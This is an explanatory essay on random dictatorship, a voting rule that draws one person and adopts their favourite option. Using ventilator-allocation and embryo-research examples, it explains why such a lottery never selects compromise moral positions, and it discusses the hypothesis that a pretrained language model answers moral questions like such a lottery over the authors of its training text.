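# Why lotteries over first choices never select compromise moral positions

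## What is a lottery over first choices, and why describe a language model as one?

Random dictatorship, also called random ballot, is a rule from social choice theory, the field that studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Everyone in a group names a favourite option, a draw picks one person, and the group adopts that person's favourite. An option that everybody likes second best and nobody likes best therefore cannot win, and on a moral question that option may well be the compromise.

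Some researchers have suggested that a language model, an AI system that writes text by predicting it piece by piece, works something like a random dictatorship over the people who wrote its training text. If they are right, a model answering a moral question would pass over the same compromises.

### Options, rankings and camps

A group must end up with exactly one option from a list. For a moral question, the options are the positions someone might take on it. Each person ranks the options from best to worst, without ties. A ranking records only order, so it does not show whether someone's second choice is nearly as good as the first or barely tolerable.

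A camp is a group of people who rank the options in the same order. Every person has a weight, the weights add up to one, and a camp's weight is the total weight of its members. In an ordinary vote, everyone has equal weight, so a camp's weight is its share of the voters. The definitions also allow unequal weights, which are needed for language models because some authors write far more than others.

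Random dictatorship draws one person, with a probability equal to that person's weight, and adopts whatever the person ranks first. So the probability of an option x is

p(x) = the summed weight of everyone who ranks x first.

The result is a lottery, which assigns a probability to each option. *Rolling the Dice* (Brandt 2017), a survey of voting rules that use chance, gives an example with five people. Three rank a > b > c and two rank b > c > a. Random dictatorship gives option a a probability of 3/5, option b 2/5 and option c 0. If the first three people instead rank a > c > b, the lottery stays the same.

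When two people disagree about two options, any rule that picks a winner without chance has to favour one of the people or one of the options, as Brandt points out. A coin toss favours neither. Random dictatorship extends the coin toss to larger groups by letting one person, chosen at random, decide. If 60% of a group prefers one of two options, majority rule gives them their way every time, while random dictatorship gives them their way 60% of the time and leaves the other 40% a real chance. The term "dictatorship" is accurate because one person decides alone, but it sounds a little harsh for a rule under which nobody knows beforehand who that person will be.

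Brandt notes that the probabilities can also stand for shares of something divisible, such as time or a budget, instead of the chances in a single draw. Both readings fit a language model that answers the same question for many people, because p(x) is both the chance that a given user gets answer x and roughly the share of all users who get it.

### Where the rule comes from

The standard reference is *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977), in which the philosopher Allan Gibbard describes the rule as putting the ballots in a hat, drawing one, and choosing the option ranked first on it. The rule is older than that paper, and Gibbard refers readers to his own 1973 paper and to one from the same year by the economist Richard Zeckhauser. He gives it as the first of three "unattractive" examples of strategyproof rules, under which nobody can gain by misreporting a ranking,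 and then proves that the more attractive ones people might have hoped for do not exist.

The legal scholar Akhil Amar (1984) treated the rule more favorably in *Choosing Representatives by Lottery Voting*, offering it as a thought experiment about electing legislatures. He credited earlier sketches to the philosopher Robert Paul Wolff and the legal theorist Bruce Ackerman. Citizens would vote in local districts much as they do now, but a single ballot drawn at random would decide each seat. A candidate with 60% of the votes would have a 60% chance of winning. Amar was concerned about minorities who lose in district after district and so win hardly any seats. The lottery corrects this over many draws. In a legislature of a hundred seats, a party with 5% support everywhere would have at least a 90% chance of winning between two and eight seats.

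Amar thought the lottery was a bad way to choose a governor, because one person cannot be a cross-section of the public, and with only one seat to fill, the results cannot average out. He also thought it was a bad way to decide individual bills, because the losers could resubmit their proposal the next day and perhaps get the opposite result. In his view, legislators should decide bills by majority vote.

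These limits matter here because a moral question with one answer is much more like a bill than like a hundred seats. The lottery is also only the first stage of Amar's scheme. The winners then meet, argue and vote, so they can still adopt a policy that no voter put first. A lottery run directly over moral positions has no second stage in which that could happen.

### The last ventilator

Suppose a hospital has one ventilator left and several patients who need it. The staff are considering four policies:

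- S: give it to the patient with the best odds of survival.
- Y: give it to the youngest patient.
- L: hold a draw in which every patient has an equal chance.
- M: use a points system that mixes the other three, for instance by scoring survival odds and youth and drawing lots between patients with similar scores.

(The draw in L is between patients. It is a different thing from the draw in a random dictatorship, which picks a member of the group that is choosing the policy.)

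Three camps of equal size disagree about what to do:

| Place | Survival camp | Youth camp | Draw camp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | S | Y | L |
| 2nd | M | M | M |
| 3rd | Y | L | S |
| 4th | L | S | Y |

M, the points system, is a compromise option, meaning that nobody ranks it first but everyone prefers it to the other camps' favourites. The survival camp most wants S, but it would rather have M than either of the policies its opponents want. The other two camps are in the same position with their own favourites. The rankings show only the order of these preferences, not their strength.

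M is also a Condorcet winner, which is an option that a majority prefers to each other option, taken one at a time. The name comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. To check whether an option qualifies, compare it with its rivals in pairs:

- M against S: the survival camp prefers S, while the youth and draw camps prefer M.
- M against Y: the youth camp prefers Y, while the survival and draw camps prefer M.
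- M against L: the draw camp prefers L, while the survival and youth camps prefer M.

M beats every rival two to one. Without M, the group would have no Condorcet winner, because the three favourites form a cycle: S beats Y, Y beats L, and L beats S, each by two to one. Such cycles are a well-known problem for majority voting, and the points system resolves this one.

Random dictatorship uses only first choices. One third of the group ranks S first, one third Y and one third L, so each gets a probability of one third. Nobody ranks M, the points system, first, so it gets zero. Whichever policy is drawn, two thirds of the group would have preferred the points system.

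### Limits on embryo research

The ventilator case is kind to the compromise, since majorities support it against everything else. A second example is less kind. Suppose a country has to decide how long researchers may keep human embryos in the laboratory. It could set no limit, it could require them to stop at 14 days after fertilisation, or it could ban the research altogether. There are two camps:

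- 55% of people rank no limit > 14-day limit > ban.
- 45% of people rank ban > 14-day limit > no limit.

The 14-day limit is again a compromise option, because nobody ranks it first and each camp prefers it to the other camp's first choice. Under random dictatorship, the probability is 55% for having no limit, 45% for the ban and zero for the 14-day limit.

But the 14-day limit is not a Condorcet winner. It loses to no limit by 45 to 55, and no limit also beats the ban by the same margin, so no limit is the Condorcet winner. The examples differ in the size of the largest camp. In both, every rival is some camp's favourite, and only that camp prefers it to the compromise. The compromise therefore wins all its pairwise votes if every camp is smaller than half, but not if one camp makes up half or more of the voters. The distinction between a compromise and a Condorcet winner matters because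 a rule that reliably finds Condorcet winners will choose M for the ventilator but will not choose the 14-day limit.

The numbers in both examples are invented, and real opinion on either question includes many more than two or three rankings. Some people think a points system or a 14-day limit is the best policy, and a random dictatorship would give those options whatever weight these people have. The examples leave them out to show the case where the compromise is nobody's first choice.

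### A language model as a mixture over authors

A pretrained language model has learned only to predict a very large body of text, and has not yet been trained to be a helpful assistant. Many people wrote that text, and they disagree. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, illustrated the effect of this with a toy encyclopedia in which each article has a single author, drawn from three equally common types. The first type believes one set of statements, the second believes a different set, and the third believes everything in both, including the contradictions. Andreas generated 10,000 articles, trained a small neural network on them without labels showing which type wrote each one, and then had the network generate new articles. Of these, 31% fitted the first type, 33% the second, and 36% only the third. Two articles could contradict each other, but each read as the work of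 one type of author, and the types appeared in nearly the same proportions as in the original encyclopedia.

This is the mixture over authors: a description of the model's output as a weighted average of what different authors would write. *SoK* (2023), a paper on what language models memorise, puts it into a formula for writing styles. In simplified notation,

p(y) = Σ w(a) · p(a, y), summed over all authors a,

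where p(a, y) is the probability that author a would write the text y, and w(a) is how prevalent that author's style is in the model's output. Now let y be an answer to a moral question instead of a sample of style, and suppose that every author always argues for his or her own first choice. Then p(a, y) equals 1 for the authors who rank y first and 0 for all the others. The sum shrinks to the total weight of the authors who rank y first, which is the formula for random dictatorship. Sampling one answer from the model is then just like drawing one author and asking for that author's favourite.

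Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that a pretrained model already works somewhat like a random dictatorship. Everyone who contributed to the training data counts as a voter, with a weight that depends on how much text they produced. This is a short remark in an appendix with no accompanying experiment, so it is best taken as a hypothesis. Developers could also adopt random dictatorship on purpose, to combine people's conflicting preferences in one model. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study this use in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* and illustrate their methods with real preferences about kidney allocation and trolley problems.

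The hypothesis depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that authors write in favour of what they like best, not what they could live with. The second is that the model stays with one author for the length of an answer. Andreas gives some reason for caution about the second. A language model does not settle on an author before it starts. Hints about who is speaking build up word by word, and although earlier words constrain later ones, real models keep to a single point of view less cleanly than the toy network did. The hypothesis still makes a testable prediction. Suppose the three ventilator camps had written equal amounts of the training text, and the model were asked the question three hundred times. It should choose S, Y and L about a hundred times each and never choose the points system.

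## Why can such a lottery never pick an option that nobody ranks first?

The group adopts the favourite of whoever the draw picks, so an option that nobody ranks first can never be chosen. In the formula, p(x) is the sum of the weights of the people who rank x first, so if nobody does, p(x) = 0.

### Weights, repeated draws and lower places

This argument doesn't depend on the sizes of the weights. In the ventilator case, the survival camp could have 98% of the weight and the other two camps 1% each, and the points system would still have a probability of zero. Changing the weights only moves probability among S, Y and L. This makes it easier to test the idea that a language model is a mixture over authors, because the prediction for M doesn't depend on how much weight each author has, which nobody knows for a real model.

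Repeating the lottery does not give M a chance either. If an option has probability p in one draw, the probability that it comes up at least once in n independent draws is 1 − (1 − p)^n. An option with a weight of one in a thousand has about a 63% chance of coming up at least once in a thousand draws. For M, p is 0, so this probability is 0 for every n. The same is true if the draws are not independent or the weights change between draws, because no single draw can produce M.

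Only a person's first choice affects the lottery. Brandt, Lederer and Romen (2022), in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes*, write the equal-weight version of random dictatorship as the list (1/n, 0, …, 0), which shows how much probability each of the n voters gives to the options in their ranking, from first to last. A voter's second choice gets zero, the same as their last choice, so an option that nobody ranks first has no chance of being picked. They count it as a disadvantage that random dictatorships "do not allow for compromise".

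### The compromise set

Chatterji, Sen and Zeng (2014), in *A Characterization of Single-Peaked Preferences via Random Social Choice Functions*, made the complaint precise by defining which options count as compromises. Let F be the set of everyone's favourites. An option x belongs to the compromise set if

every person i prefers x to every option in F other than i's own favourite.

When people have different favourites, no member of F can meet this condition. For S to meet it in the ventilator case, the youth camp would have to prefer S to every favourite except Y. S is itself one of those favourites, so the camp would have to prefer S to S. If everyone has the same favourite, there is nothing to compromise about, and the compromise set is empty.

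Their example has two voters and a thousand options. Voter 1's favourite is voter 2's thousandth choice, and the other way round, while both voters rank some third option second. Whichever way the draw goes, one voter gets the best of a thousand options and the other gets the worst. Chatterji and colleagues think that any reasonable rule would give the shared second choice at least some chance. They propose two conditions:

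- The weak compromise property: whenever the compromise set is not empty, at least one of its members has a positive probability.
- The strong compromise property: whenever the compromise set is not empty, all of its members have a positive probability.

Random dictatorship fails both properties, because only favourites can win and the set of compromises contains no favourites. But a rule can satisfy both without favouring good compromises. In the thousand-option example, each voter ranks the other's favourite last, so all 998 remaining options count as compromises, including any option that both voters rank 999th. Few people would call that option a good compromise. Yet a rule could satisfy the weak property by giving a small chance to that option and none to the other compromises, and the strong property requires giving it a chance.

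The ventilator case is tidier. The favourites are S, Y and L, and each camp prefers two options to the favourites of the other camps:

| Camp | Favourites of the other camps | Options it prefers to both |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Y, L | S, M |
| Youth | S, L | Y, M |
| Draw | S, Y | L, M |

Only M appears in the last column of every row, so the compromise set is {M}. Because the set has one member, the weak and strong properties both require only that M have a positive probability, even if it is one in a million. Applying the same method to embryo research gives a compromise set containing only the 14-day limit, regardless of the sizes of the two camps.

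In the published version of the paper, *A characterization of single-peaked preferences via random social choice functions*, Chatterji, Sen and Zeng (2016) replaced both properties with a narrower one. It applies only when the voters form two groups of equal or nearly equal size. Voters within each group must have identical rankings, and the two groups must have different favourites but the same second choice. The property requires that second choice to have a positive probability. They chose equal groups because the case for compromise is strongest there, but the proof of their main theorem, which links the property to a particular pattern of preferences, works for any split into two groups. Only the 2014 definition covers the three-way disagreement about the ventilator.

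Zero is a defensible probability, though, for a rule that has no information about people's rankings beyond their first choices. Suppose all three ventilator camps come to detest the points system, M, and move it from second place to last. Their first choices stay the same, so the rule has to give M the same probability as before. Chatterji and colleagues pointed out in a 2014 paper that if such a rule gave M a chance when everyone ranked it second, it would also have to give M a chance when everyone ranked it last.

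### When a few people do rank the compromise first

Suppose a few people think the 14-day limit on embryo research is the best policy, and everyone else splits evenly:

- 49% rank no limit > 14-day limit > ban.
- 2% rank the 14-day limit first.
- 49% rank ban > 14-day limit > no limit.

The 14-day limit is now the Condorcet winner. It beats no limit by 51 to 49, with support from its own 2% and the 49% who want a ban, and it beats the ban by the same margin. Random dictatorship selects it with a probability of only 2%. In the other 98% of draws, the group gets a policy that a majority likes less than the 14-day limit.

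So "never" no longer applies, but the 98% who rank the limit second still contribute nothing. In a hundred draws the limit would come up about twice, and there is a 13% chance that it would not come up at all. (In a language model, the sampling temperature, a setting that exaggerates or flattens the differences between probabilities, could shrink or swell such a small share.)

Once anyone ranks the 14-day limit first, it becomes a favourite and drops out of the compromise set, leaving the set empty. A rule could then give the limit a 2% chance, or none, without violating either compromise property. Anyone who objects to the 2% has to appeal to something else, such as the two majorities.

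### Options on a line

M wins every pairwise vote in the ventilator case without a single first choice. On some kinds of question that cannot happen.

In *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022) explain the best-known condition that rules it out, which is that preferences are single-peaked. This means that the options lie in order along a line, such as tax rates from low to high, and each person likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite in either direction. They note that it would be odd for a politician whose favourite income tax rate is 20% to rank 70% second and 40% third.

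If an odd number of voters are lined up in the order of their favourites, the option c favoured by the voter in the middle, the median voter, is the Condorcet winner. The median voter and everyone further right prefer c to any option on its left, and together they are a majority. The median voter and everyone further left form a majority for c against any option on its right. Since c is the median voter's first choice, random dictatorship gives it some chance of being chosen, though perhaps a very small one. If 50 people want no limit on embryo research, 50 want a ban and one wants the 14-day limit, the limit is the Condorcet winner, and the lottery chooses it with a probability of 1/101.

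The lottery still cannot pick the 14-day limit in the original example. The three policies do lie on a line from most permissive to most restrictive, and both camps have single-peaked preferences. But with a 55% to 45% split, the median voter belongs to the larger camp and wants no limit. The theorem guarantees only that some voter ranks the Condorcet winner first, and the Condorcet winner need not be the compromise.

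The guarantee weakens when an even number of voters produces ties. Elkind and colleagues give an example with five options in a row, a to e, and six voters whose favourites are a, a, b, d, d and e. Options b, c and d are weak Condorcet winners, meaning that each beats or ties with every other option. Nobody ranks c first, so random dictatorship gives it zero probability. Options a and e, which are not weak Condorcet winners, together get a probability of one half.

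The ventilator policies fit on a star, with M at the centre and S, Y and L at the tips, but they do not fit on a line. On a line, nobody would rank the middle one of any three policies lowest of the three. Yet among S, Y and L, the survival camp ranks L lowest, the youth camp S and the draw camp Y. The 2016 paper by Chatterji and colleagues uses a definition of single-peakedness that covers branching shapes such as the star. It requires that, moving outwards from a person's favourite, the person prefers each option to the ones beyond it. The path from S, the survival camp's favourite, to either Y or L runs through M, and the survival camp prefers M to both. The same holds for the other camps.

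So on a star, the centre can beat every other option without being anyone's first choice, even with an odd number of voters. The median voter's first choice is certain to win only on a line, so the theorem is reassuring only to the extent that moral disagreements tend to have that shape. A dispute about how strict a rule should be looks like a line, but a dispute between several principles, with a mixed policy that borrows from each, looks more like a star.

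### Joint favourites

The rankings so far have had no ties. If people may rank several options equally best, "adopt that person's favourite" doesn't determine which of them to adopt. Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong (2015), in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, describe the usual way to extend the rule, random serial dictatorship. A draw puts everyone in a random order. The first person eliminates everything except their joint favourites, the second person does the same with the remaining options, and so on through the last person. If several options are left, another draw decides between them.

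Suppose the 55% who want no limit on embryo research come to regard a 14-day limit as equally good, while the other 45% still rank ban > 14-day limit > no limit. If a member of the smaller camp comes first in the order, the ban wins. If a member of the larger camp comes first, both no limit and the 14-day limit stay on the list until someone from the smaller camp picks the 14-day limit. The 14-day limit now wins with a probability of 55%, the ban with 45%, and no limit with zero, even though nobody ranks the 14-day limit alone in first place.

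The original proof changes only slightly if people can have joint favourites. The first person in the order eliminates every option that isn't one of their favourites, so an option that everyone ranks strictly second still can't be chosen.

Ties can also let in options that help nobody. In an example from Brandl and colleagues, there are four voters:

- Voter 1 ranks a and c joint first, then b, then d.
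- Voter 2 ranks b and d joint first, then a, then c.
- Voter 3 ranks a > d > b > c.
- Voter 4 ranks b > c > a > d.

Random serial dictatorship gives a and b a probability of 5/12 each, and c and d 1/12 each. Nobody has c or d as a sole favourite, so these options get their chance only through ties. All four voters would be better off with a coin toss between a and b, however strong or weak their preferences are. The paper proves that, with at least four people and four options, no extension of random dictatorship to ties can treat all people alike and all options alike, avoid lotteries that everyone would want to replace, and remain strategyproof.

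### A separate draw for each issue

An option can be a package of decisions on several issues. Suppose a country must decide whether to allow embryo research and whether to fund it with public money. Half the people want the research allowed and funded, and the other half want neither. If one draw settles both issues, each of these packages has a probability of 1/2. A mixed package, such as allowing the research without funding it, has a probability of 0 because nobody ranks it first.

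Now suppose the country draws one person to settle whether to allow the research, and then draws again to settle the funding. Each of the four possible packages has a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and two of them are nobody's favourite. Chatterji, Roy and Sen (2012), in *The structure of strategy-proof random social choice functions over product domains*, call rules of this kind generalized random dictatorships. Mixed packages become more likely as the number of issues grows. If two equal camps disagreed on ten yes-or-no issues, the chance that one camp or the other would get its whole package would be 1 in 512.

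One mixed package in the embryo case looks like a sensible trade, because the research goes ahead but people who object to it do not have to pay for it. The other is incoherent, because it sets aside public money for banned research. Separate draws combine people's answers without regard to how anyone ranks the resulting package, and they make these two equally likely. The 2016 paper by Chatterji and colleagues includes a case in which two voters' favourite packages differ on both issues, and both voters rank one mixed package second and the other third. Separate draws with equal weights would also give each of those mixed packages a probability of 1/4.

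Incoherent packages are likely wherever the right answer to one question depends on the answer to another. Lang, in *Voting on combinatorial domains*, gives the example of a group choosing a shared menu of roast chicken or vegetable curry, with red or white wine. Someone who wants red wine with the chicken might well want white with the curry, so it makes little sense to take that person's choice of wine when somebody else has picked the food. The same difficulty affects strategyproofness. Chatterji and Zeng (2019), in *Random mechanism design on multidimensional domains*, show that generalized random dictatorships are all strategyproof only if each person is better off getting their favourite answer on any one issue, whatever the answers to the others. People who want embryo research funded may not meet this condition, since they have no use for the money if the research is banned.

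Majority voting on separate issues can also produce a package that nobody asked for. Endriss (2014), in *Computational Social Choice*, presents a case with 13 voters and three yes-or-no issues. Nine voters want exactly one yes, three for each issue. The other four want at least two, one voter for each possible combination. Each issue gets seven votes for no and six for yes, so the majority result is no to everything. Endriss (2024), in *Voting in Combinatorial Domains*, remarks that nobody voted for that combination. If an independent draw settled each issue instead, three noes would be the most likely of the eight packages, with a probability of (7/13)^3, or about 16%.

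Separate draws make trades between issues possible, but Chatterji, Roy and Sen found that the probabilities for any one issue are still those of a random dictatorship. If the first question has three possible answers and nobody's favourite package includes the middle one, the 14-day limit, then no combination of draws can select it. Chatterji and Zeng accordingly note that these rules sometimes ignore compromises.

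### How finely someone describes the options

Whether an option has a probability of zero can depend on how finely the list divides the options. Suppose 47% of people want no limit on embryo research, 47% want a ban, and the other 6% want a limit of either 7 or 21 days. If the list gives each number of days separately, a 14-day limit has a probability of zero because nobody ranks it first, but a single entry for "some limit of a few weeks or less" would have a probability of 6%.

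Random dictatorship is fairly robust to splitting one option into similar versions. Suppose S, the policy of giving the ventilator to the patient with the best odds of survival, comes in two versions. S1 uses the odds of surviving a month and S2 uses the odds of surviving a year, and everyone ranks the two versions next to each other. Y and L keep their probabilities of one third, and the two versions of S share the remaining third. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* calls this property cloning-consistency.

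But *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) also notes that random dictatorship fails a stronger condition, composition-consistency, which requires the versions to divide their third in the same proportions as they would if everyone voted on those versions alone. If the survival camp prefers S1 and the other two camps prefer S2, a random dictatorship between only these two versions would give S1 one third and S2 two thirds. On the full list, they should therefore get 1/9 and 2/9. Instead, S1 gets the whole third and S2 gets nothing, because the people who prefer S2 to S1 have other favourites, so their views on the two versions do not count.

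The points system is not a version of S in this sense, since the youth camp ranks M second and S last. But the two may still be hard to tell apart in practice. A language model answers the ventilator question in prose, and a researcher has to decide which option each answer supports. Suppose a third of the answers recommend going by survival odds and drawing lots between patients whose odds are nearly equal. The researcher will find support for a points system in a third of the answers if she counts these as M, and in none if she counts them as S.

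## Is anything lost when the compromise has no chance?

In some cases, everyone is worse off when the compromise has no chance. Whether this happens depends on how good people with other first choices think the compromise is, and a ranking does not record that.

### How good the compromise has to be

Suppose there are k camps of equal size. To each person, their own favourite is worth 1, the other camps' favourites are worth 0, and the compromise is worth t, which lies somewhere in between. Under a random dictatorship, a person gets their favourite with a probability of 1/k and something worth 0 the rest of the time. The expected value of the draw is therefore

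(1/k) × 1 + (1 − 1/k) × 0 = 1/k.

Adopting the compromise outright is worth t. Everyone prefers it to the draw if t is greater than 1/k, and prefers the draw if t is less than 1/k. The camps never disagree about this because they are all in the same position.

For a member of the survival camp, t is the value of q at which she is indifferent between getting the points system for certain and taking a gamble that gives her S with probability q and otherwise one of the policies she likes least. Her t depends only on her own choices, so the argument does not require comparing one person's satisfaction with another's.

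In the ventilator case the threshold is one third. Anyone who would keep the points system rather than accept an even chance of getting their favourite has a t above one half, so the draw leaves them worse off. With ten camps the threshold falls to one tenth, so in a very divided group even a rather poor compromise is better than the draw.

Giving all the other favourites a value of 0 is a simplification, since the ventilator camps do rank them. If third place is worth s and only last place is worth 0, the draw is worth (1 + s)/3, and M has to be worth more than that. For s = 0.2, the threshold rises to 0.4. Once s reaches one half, the draw is worth no more than third place, so M always passes because it is in second place.

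When camps differ in size, each compares t with its own weight. The 55% who want no limit on embryo research prefer the 14-day limit to the draw only if they value it above 0.55, while for the 45% who want a ban the threshold is 0.45. If both camps value the limit at 0.5, the larger camp prefers the draw and the smaller one prefers the limit. The camps may also value the limit very differently. Someone who thinks an embryo has the moral standing of a person from fertilisation might value it at 0.1, and would then much rather have a 45% chance of a ban.

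A rule that relied on t would have to ask people to report it, and they might exaggerate. The economists Tilman Börgers and Peter Postl have studied this problem for the case of two people.

### What the rankings show on their own

Even without t, M has something in its favor. A member of the survival camp prefers the drawn policy to M if the draw picks S, which has a one-in-three chance, and prefers M if it picks Y or L. The same reasoning applies to the other two camps and their own first choices. Each camp therefore has a two-in-three chance of preferring the points system's choice to the drawn policy.

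Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong (2022), in *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences*, study this way of comparing lotteries. A person prefers one lottery to another if it is more likely to produce the better of the two outcomes, which amounts to minimising the chance of regret. They show that random dictatorship can produce a lottery when another choice would be better for some voters and worse for none. In their example, three voters rank a > b > c, one ranks b > a > c and one ranks c > a > b, so the draw selects a with probability 3/5 and b and c with probability 1/5 each. Choosing a for certain is better for the first three voters, and the other two break even. The ventilator case is a more striking failure because all three camps are strictly better off with M.

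A camp with weight w gets its favourite with probability w, so by this test it prefers the compromise exactly when w is less than one half. In the embryo case, the larger camp gets its favourite 55 times in 100, so only the smaller camp prefers the 14-day limit.

The test's weakness is that it counts how often people do better but ignores by how much. If all three ventilator camps give M a utility of 0.2, the test still favours M by two to one, although everyone has a higher expected utility from the draw. The test can also rank options inconsistently. If a person ranks a > b > c > d, the test rates a coin toss between a and d as equal to b for certain, and also as equal to a coin toss between b and c. Yet it rates b for certain above a coin toss between b and c.

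The more usual test, stochastic dominance, is more cautious. It counts one lottery as at least as good as another for a person only if its expected utility is at least as high under every set of utilities that fits the person's ranking. The survival camp's ranking fits both a t of 0.9 and a t of 0.1, so this test ranks neither M nor the draw above the other. Brandt and colleagues note that random dictatorship always passes the test, meaning that no other lottery is at least as good for everyone in this sense and better for someone.

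The ventilator case shows why. Some utilities that fit the survival camp's ranking make S worth 1 and everything else almost nothing. A lottery that is at least as good as the draw under those utilities must give S at least one third. By the same reasoning, it must give Y and L at least one third each. That uses up all the probability, so the lottery is the draw itself. The argument works for any set of rankings, so passing the test is rather uninformative. The draw passes because the rankings are always compatible with somebody caring only about their first choice, whether or not anyone does.

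### How large the loss can be

Computer scientists measure the loss by distortion, which is the best achievable total welfare divided by the expected total under the rule. When they count harms instead of benefits, they invert the ratio, so that 1 always means no loss. They usually look for the worst case, where the ratio is largest. Unlike the threshold for t, distortion adds up different people's welfare, so it needs a common scale.

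One way to get a common scale is to treat people and positions as points in a space, and to measure how bad an outcome is for a person by its distance from that person's own position. Fain, Goel and colleagues (2017) show in *Sequential Deliberation for Social Choice* that if the group adopts the position of a randomly drawn person, the expected average distance is at most twice the lowest possible. To see why, let o be the position with the lowest average distance. The distance from any person u to the drawn person v is at most the distance from u to o plus the distance from o to v. Averaged over all people and all possible draws, each of these two parts equals the average distance to o, so the total is at most double that distance.

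The bound is tight, as a star-shaped example shows. Put the compromise at the centre and k equal camps at the tips, each at a distance of 1 from the centre and 2 from each other. If the centre is chosen, everyone is at a distance of 1 from the outcome. If the draw picks a tip, the camp there is at a distance of 0 and everyone else is at a distance of 2, which averages 2(1 − 1/k). This is also the ratio of the lottery's average distance to the compromise's, since the compromise's is 1. For two camps the ratio is 1, so nothing is lost. It is 4/3 for three camps, as in the ventilator case, and 1.8 for ten, and it approaches 2 as the number of camps grows.

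The bound of at most double applies in a model whose geometry rules out the best compromises. If two camps are a distance D apart, their distances to any point between them must add up to at least D. When each camp's favourite is worth 1 to it and the other's is worth 0, a compromise can be worth at most one half on average to the two camps, so none can be worth 0.99 to both. The ratio also depends on whether one compares benefits or distances. With ten camps on a star, the centre is worth 0.5 to each person and the draw 0.1, a ratio of five to one. The corresponding average distances, as fractions of the distance between camps, are 0.5 and 0.9, a ratio of only 1.8.

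The factor of two can also arise when there is no compromise to miss. Suppose 99 people want one option, one person wants another, and each person loses 1 if they don't get the option they want. The group loses 1 in total under the majority's option. Under the draw, it loses an average of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 99 = 1.98, almost twice as much. The rare draw that goes against nearly everyone matters even more if large losses count disproportionately. Fain and colleagues show that when they square the group's total loss in each outcome, the ratio of the draw's average to the best option's result has no upper limit, and in this example it is 99.

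They propose an alternative that can select the middle position. Two randomly drawn people bargain, and the previous outcome stands if they cannot agree. Then another two bargain, and so on. On a family of shapes that includes lines, stars and grids, this lowers the worst-case expected total distance between people and the outcome from 2 times the minimum to about 1.21 times. For three equal camps at the tips of a star, their formulas give the centre a 40% chance in the long run and each tip 20%, so the expected total distance falls from 4/3 of the minimum to 6/5.

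So far the group could adopt any person's exact position. If it has to choose from a fixed list that may not contain anyone's ideal, the guarantee for random dictatorship with n voters weakens to 3 − 2/n, a result that *Sensitivity and Differential Privacy in Metric Voting with Distortion below Three* (2026) credits to Anshelevich and Postl. According to *Deterministic Metric Distortion of Top-2 Voting* (2026), no rule that looks only at first choices can guarantee anything better, even if it uses chance, so any improvement in this guarantee has to come from looking further down the rankings.

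The possible improvement is substantial but limited. *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (2026) presents a rule that uses full rankings to achieve a distortion of 2.1441, and no rule can get below about 2.1126. As *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026) explains, the recent rules with the best guarantees still use something resembling random dictatorship, mixed with maximal lotteries, which are distributions over options that no other distribution beats in expected majority margin. One version of the random dictatorship part picks a random voter's favourite from a shortlist of options that do well enough in pairwise votes.

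Without the geometry, the loss can be much larger. In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Alipour and Goyal (2026) let each voter value each option anywhere from 0 to 1, and assume that voters make mistakes when ranking options by these values. The chance that a voter puts an option worth u first is proportional to e^(βu), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. The usual method for training language models on human comparisons assumes the same kind of noise. They prove that the distortion of random dictatorship is at most m·e^β for m options, and that it can grow in proportion to m.

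The bad case in the proof is a compromise worth 1 − ε to everybody, where ε is small. The other m − 1 options are each the favourite of a different camp of equal size and worthless to everyone else. As β grows and the mistakes disappear, the ratio approaches (1 − ε)(m − 1). This is the earlier threshold calculation with k = m − 1 camps and t = 1 − ε, where the compromise is worth t, the draw is worth 1/k, and the ratio is kt. The theorem gives the bound as (1 − ε)m, which is slightly more than the proof establishes. If M is worth 0.9 to all three ventilator camps, the ratio is 2.7.

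Mistakes make the compromise more likely to win here. If β is 5 and M is worth 0.9, about 37% of voters put M first by accident, and the ratio drops from 2.7 to about 1.65. If M is worth only 0.5, about 7% put it first. An option that nobody likes best can therefore win a draw among error-prone voters, but mostly when it is nearly as good as the favourites. At β = 50, fewer than 1% of voters put M first even when it is worth 0.9.

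Under the same noise, Alipour and Goyal show that two rules based on whole rankings have a guarantee that does not get worse as options are added. The Borda rule gives an option a point each time a voter ranks it above another option, and picks the option with the most points. Copeland's rule picks the option that wins the most pairwise votes. At β = 5, the distortion of both rules is at most about 5.1, and that of maximal lotteries is at most half that.

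This comparison depends heavily on the assumption of noise. In the older model, where voters make no mistakes and each person's values add up to 1, the distortion of random dictatorship grows like m^1.5, while the distortion of the Borda and Copeland rules has no upper limit. Worst cases are a poor guide to which rule is better in general, but they do show that the loss from ignoring a good compromise can be as large as the number of camps.

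### Each camp's share of the decisions

Defenders of lotteries often care less about the outcome of one decision than about who gets their way over many. Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, imagines a society in which three quarters of the people are "economizers", who care about material wealth, and one quarter are "aesthetes", who would pay more for beauty and the environment. If they face four decisions, the economizers win all four under majority rule. Tossing a coin for each decision would give the aesthetes two wins on average, which seems too many for a quarter of the population. Drawing a random vote each time would give them one on average. Amar had a similar concern about libertarians and socialists, scattered minorities of opinion who seldom appear on lists of groups that majority rule treats unfairly.

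A fixed compromise gives nobody a share in this sense. After a hundred decisions under the points system, no ventilator camp would have had its way, whereas draws would have given each camp about 33 wins. Saunders makes the value of winning explicit by counting people as self-determining only when a decision goes their way. Suppose five people always disagree with three others over eight decisions. Majority rule gives the five 40 units of self-determination, one per person per decision, and gives the three none. Letting each side decide in proportion to its numbers produces only 34 units, but all eight people get some. By the same count, a compromise that is nobody's first choice produces none.

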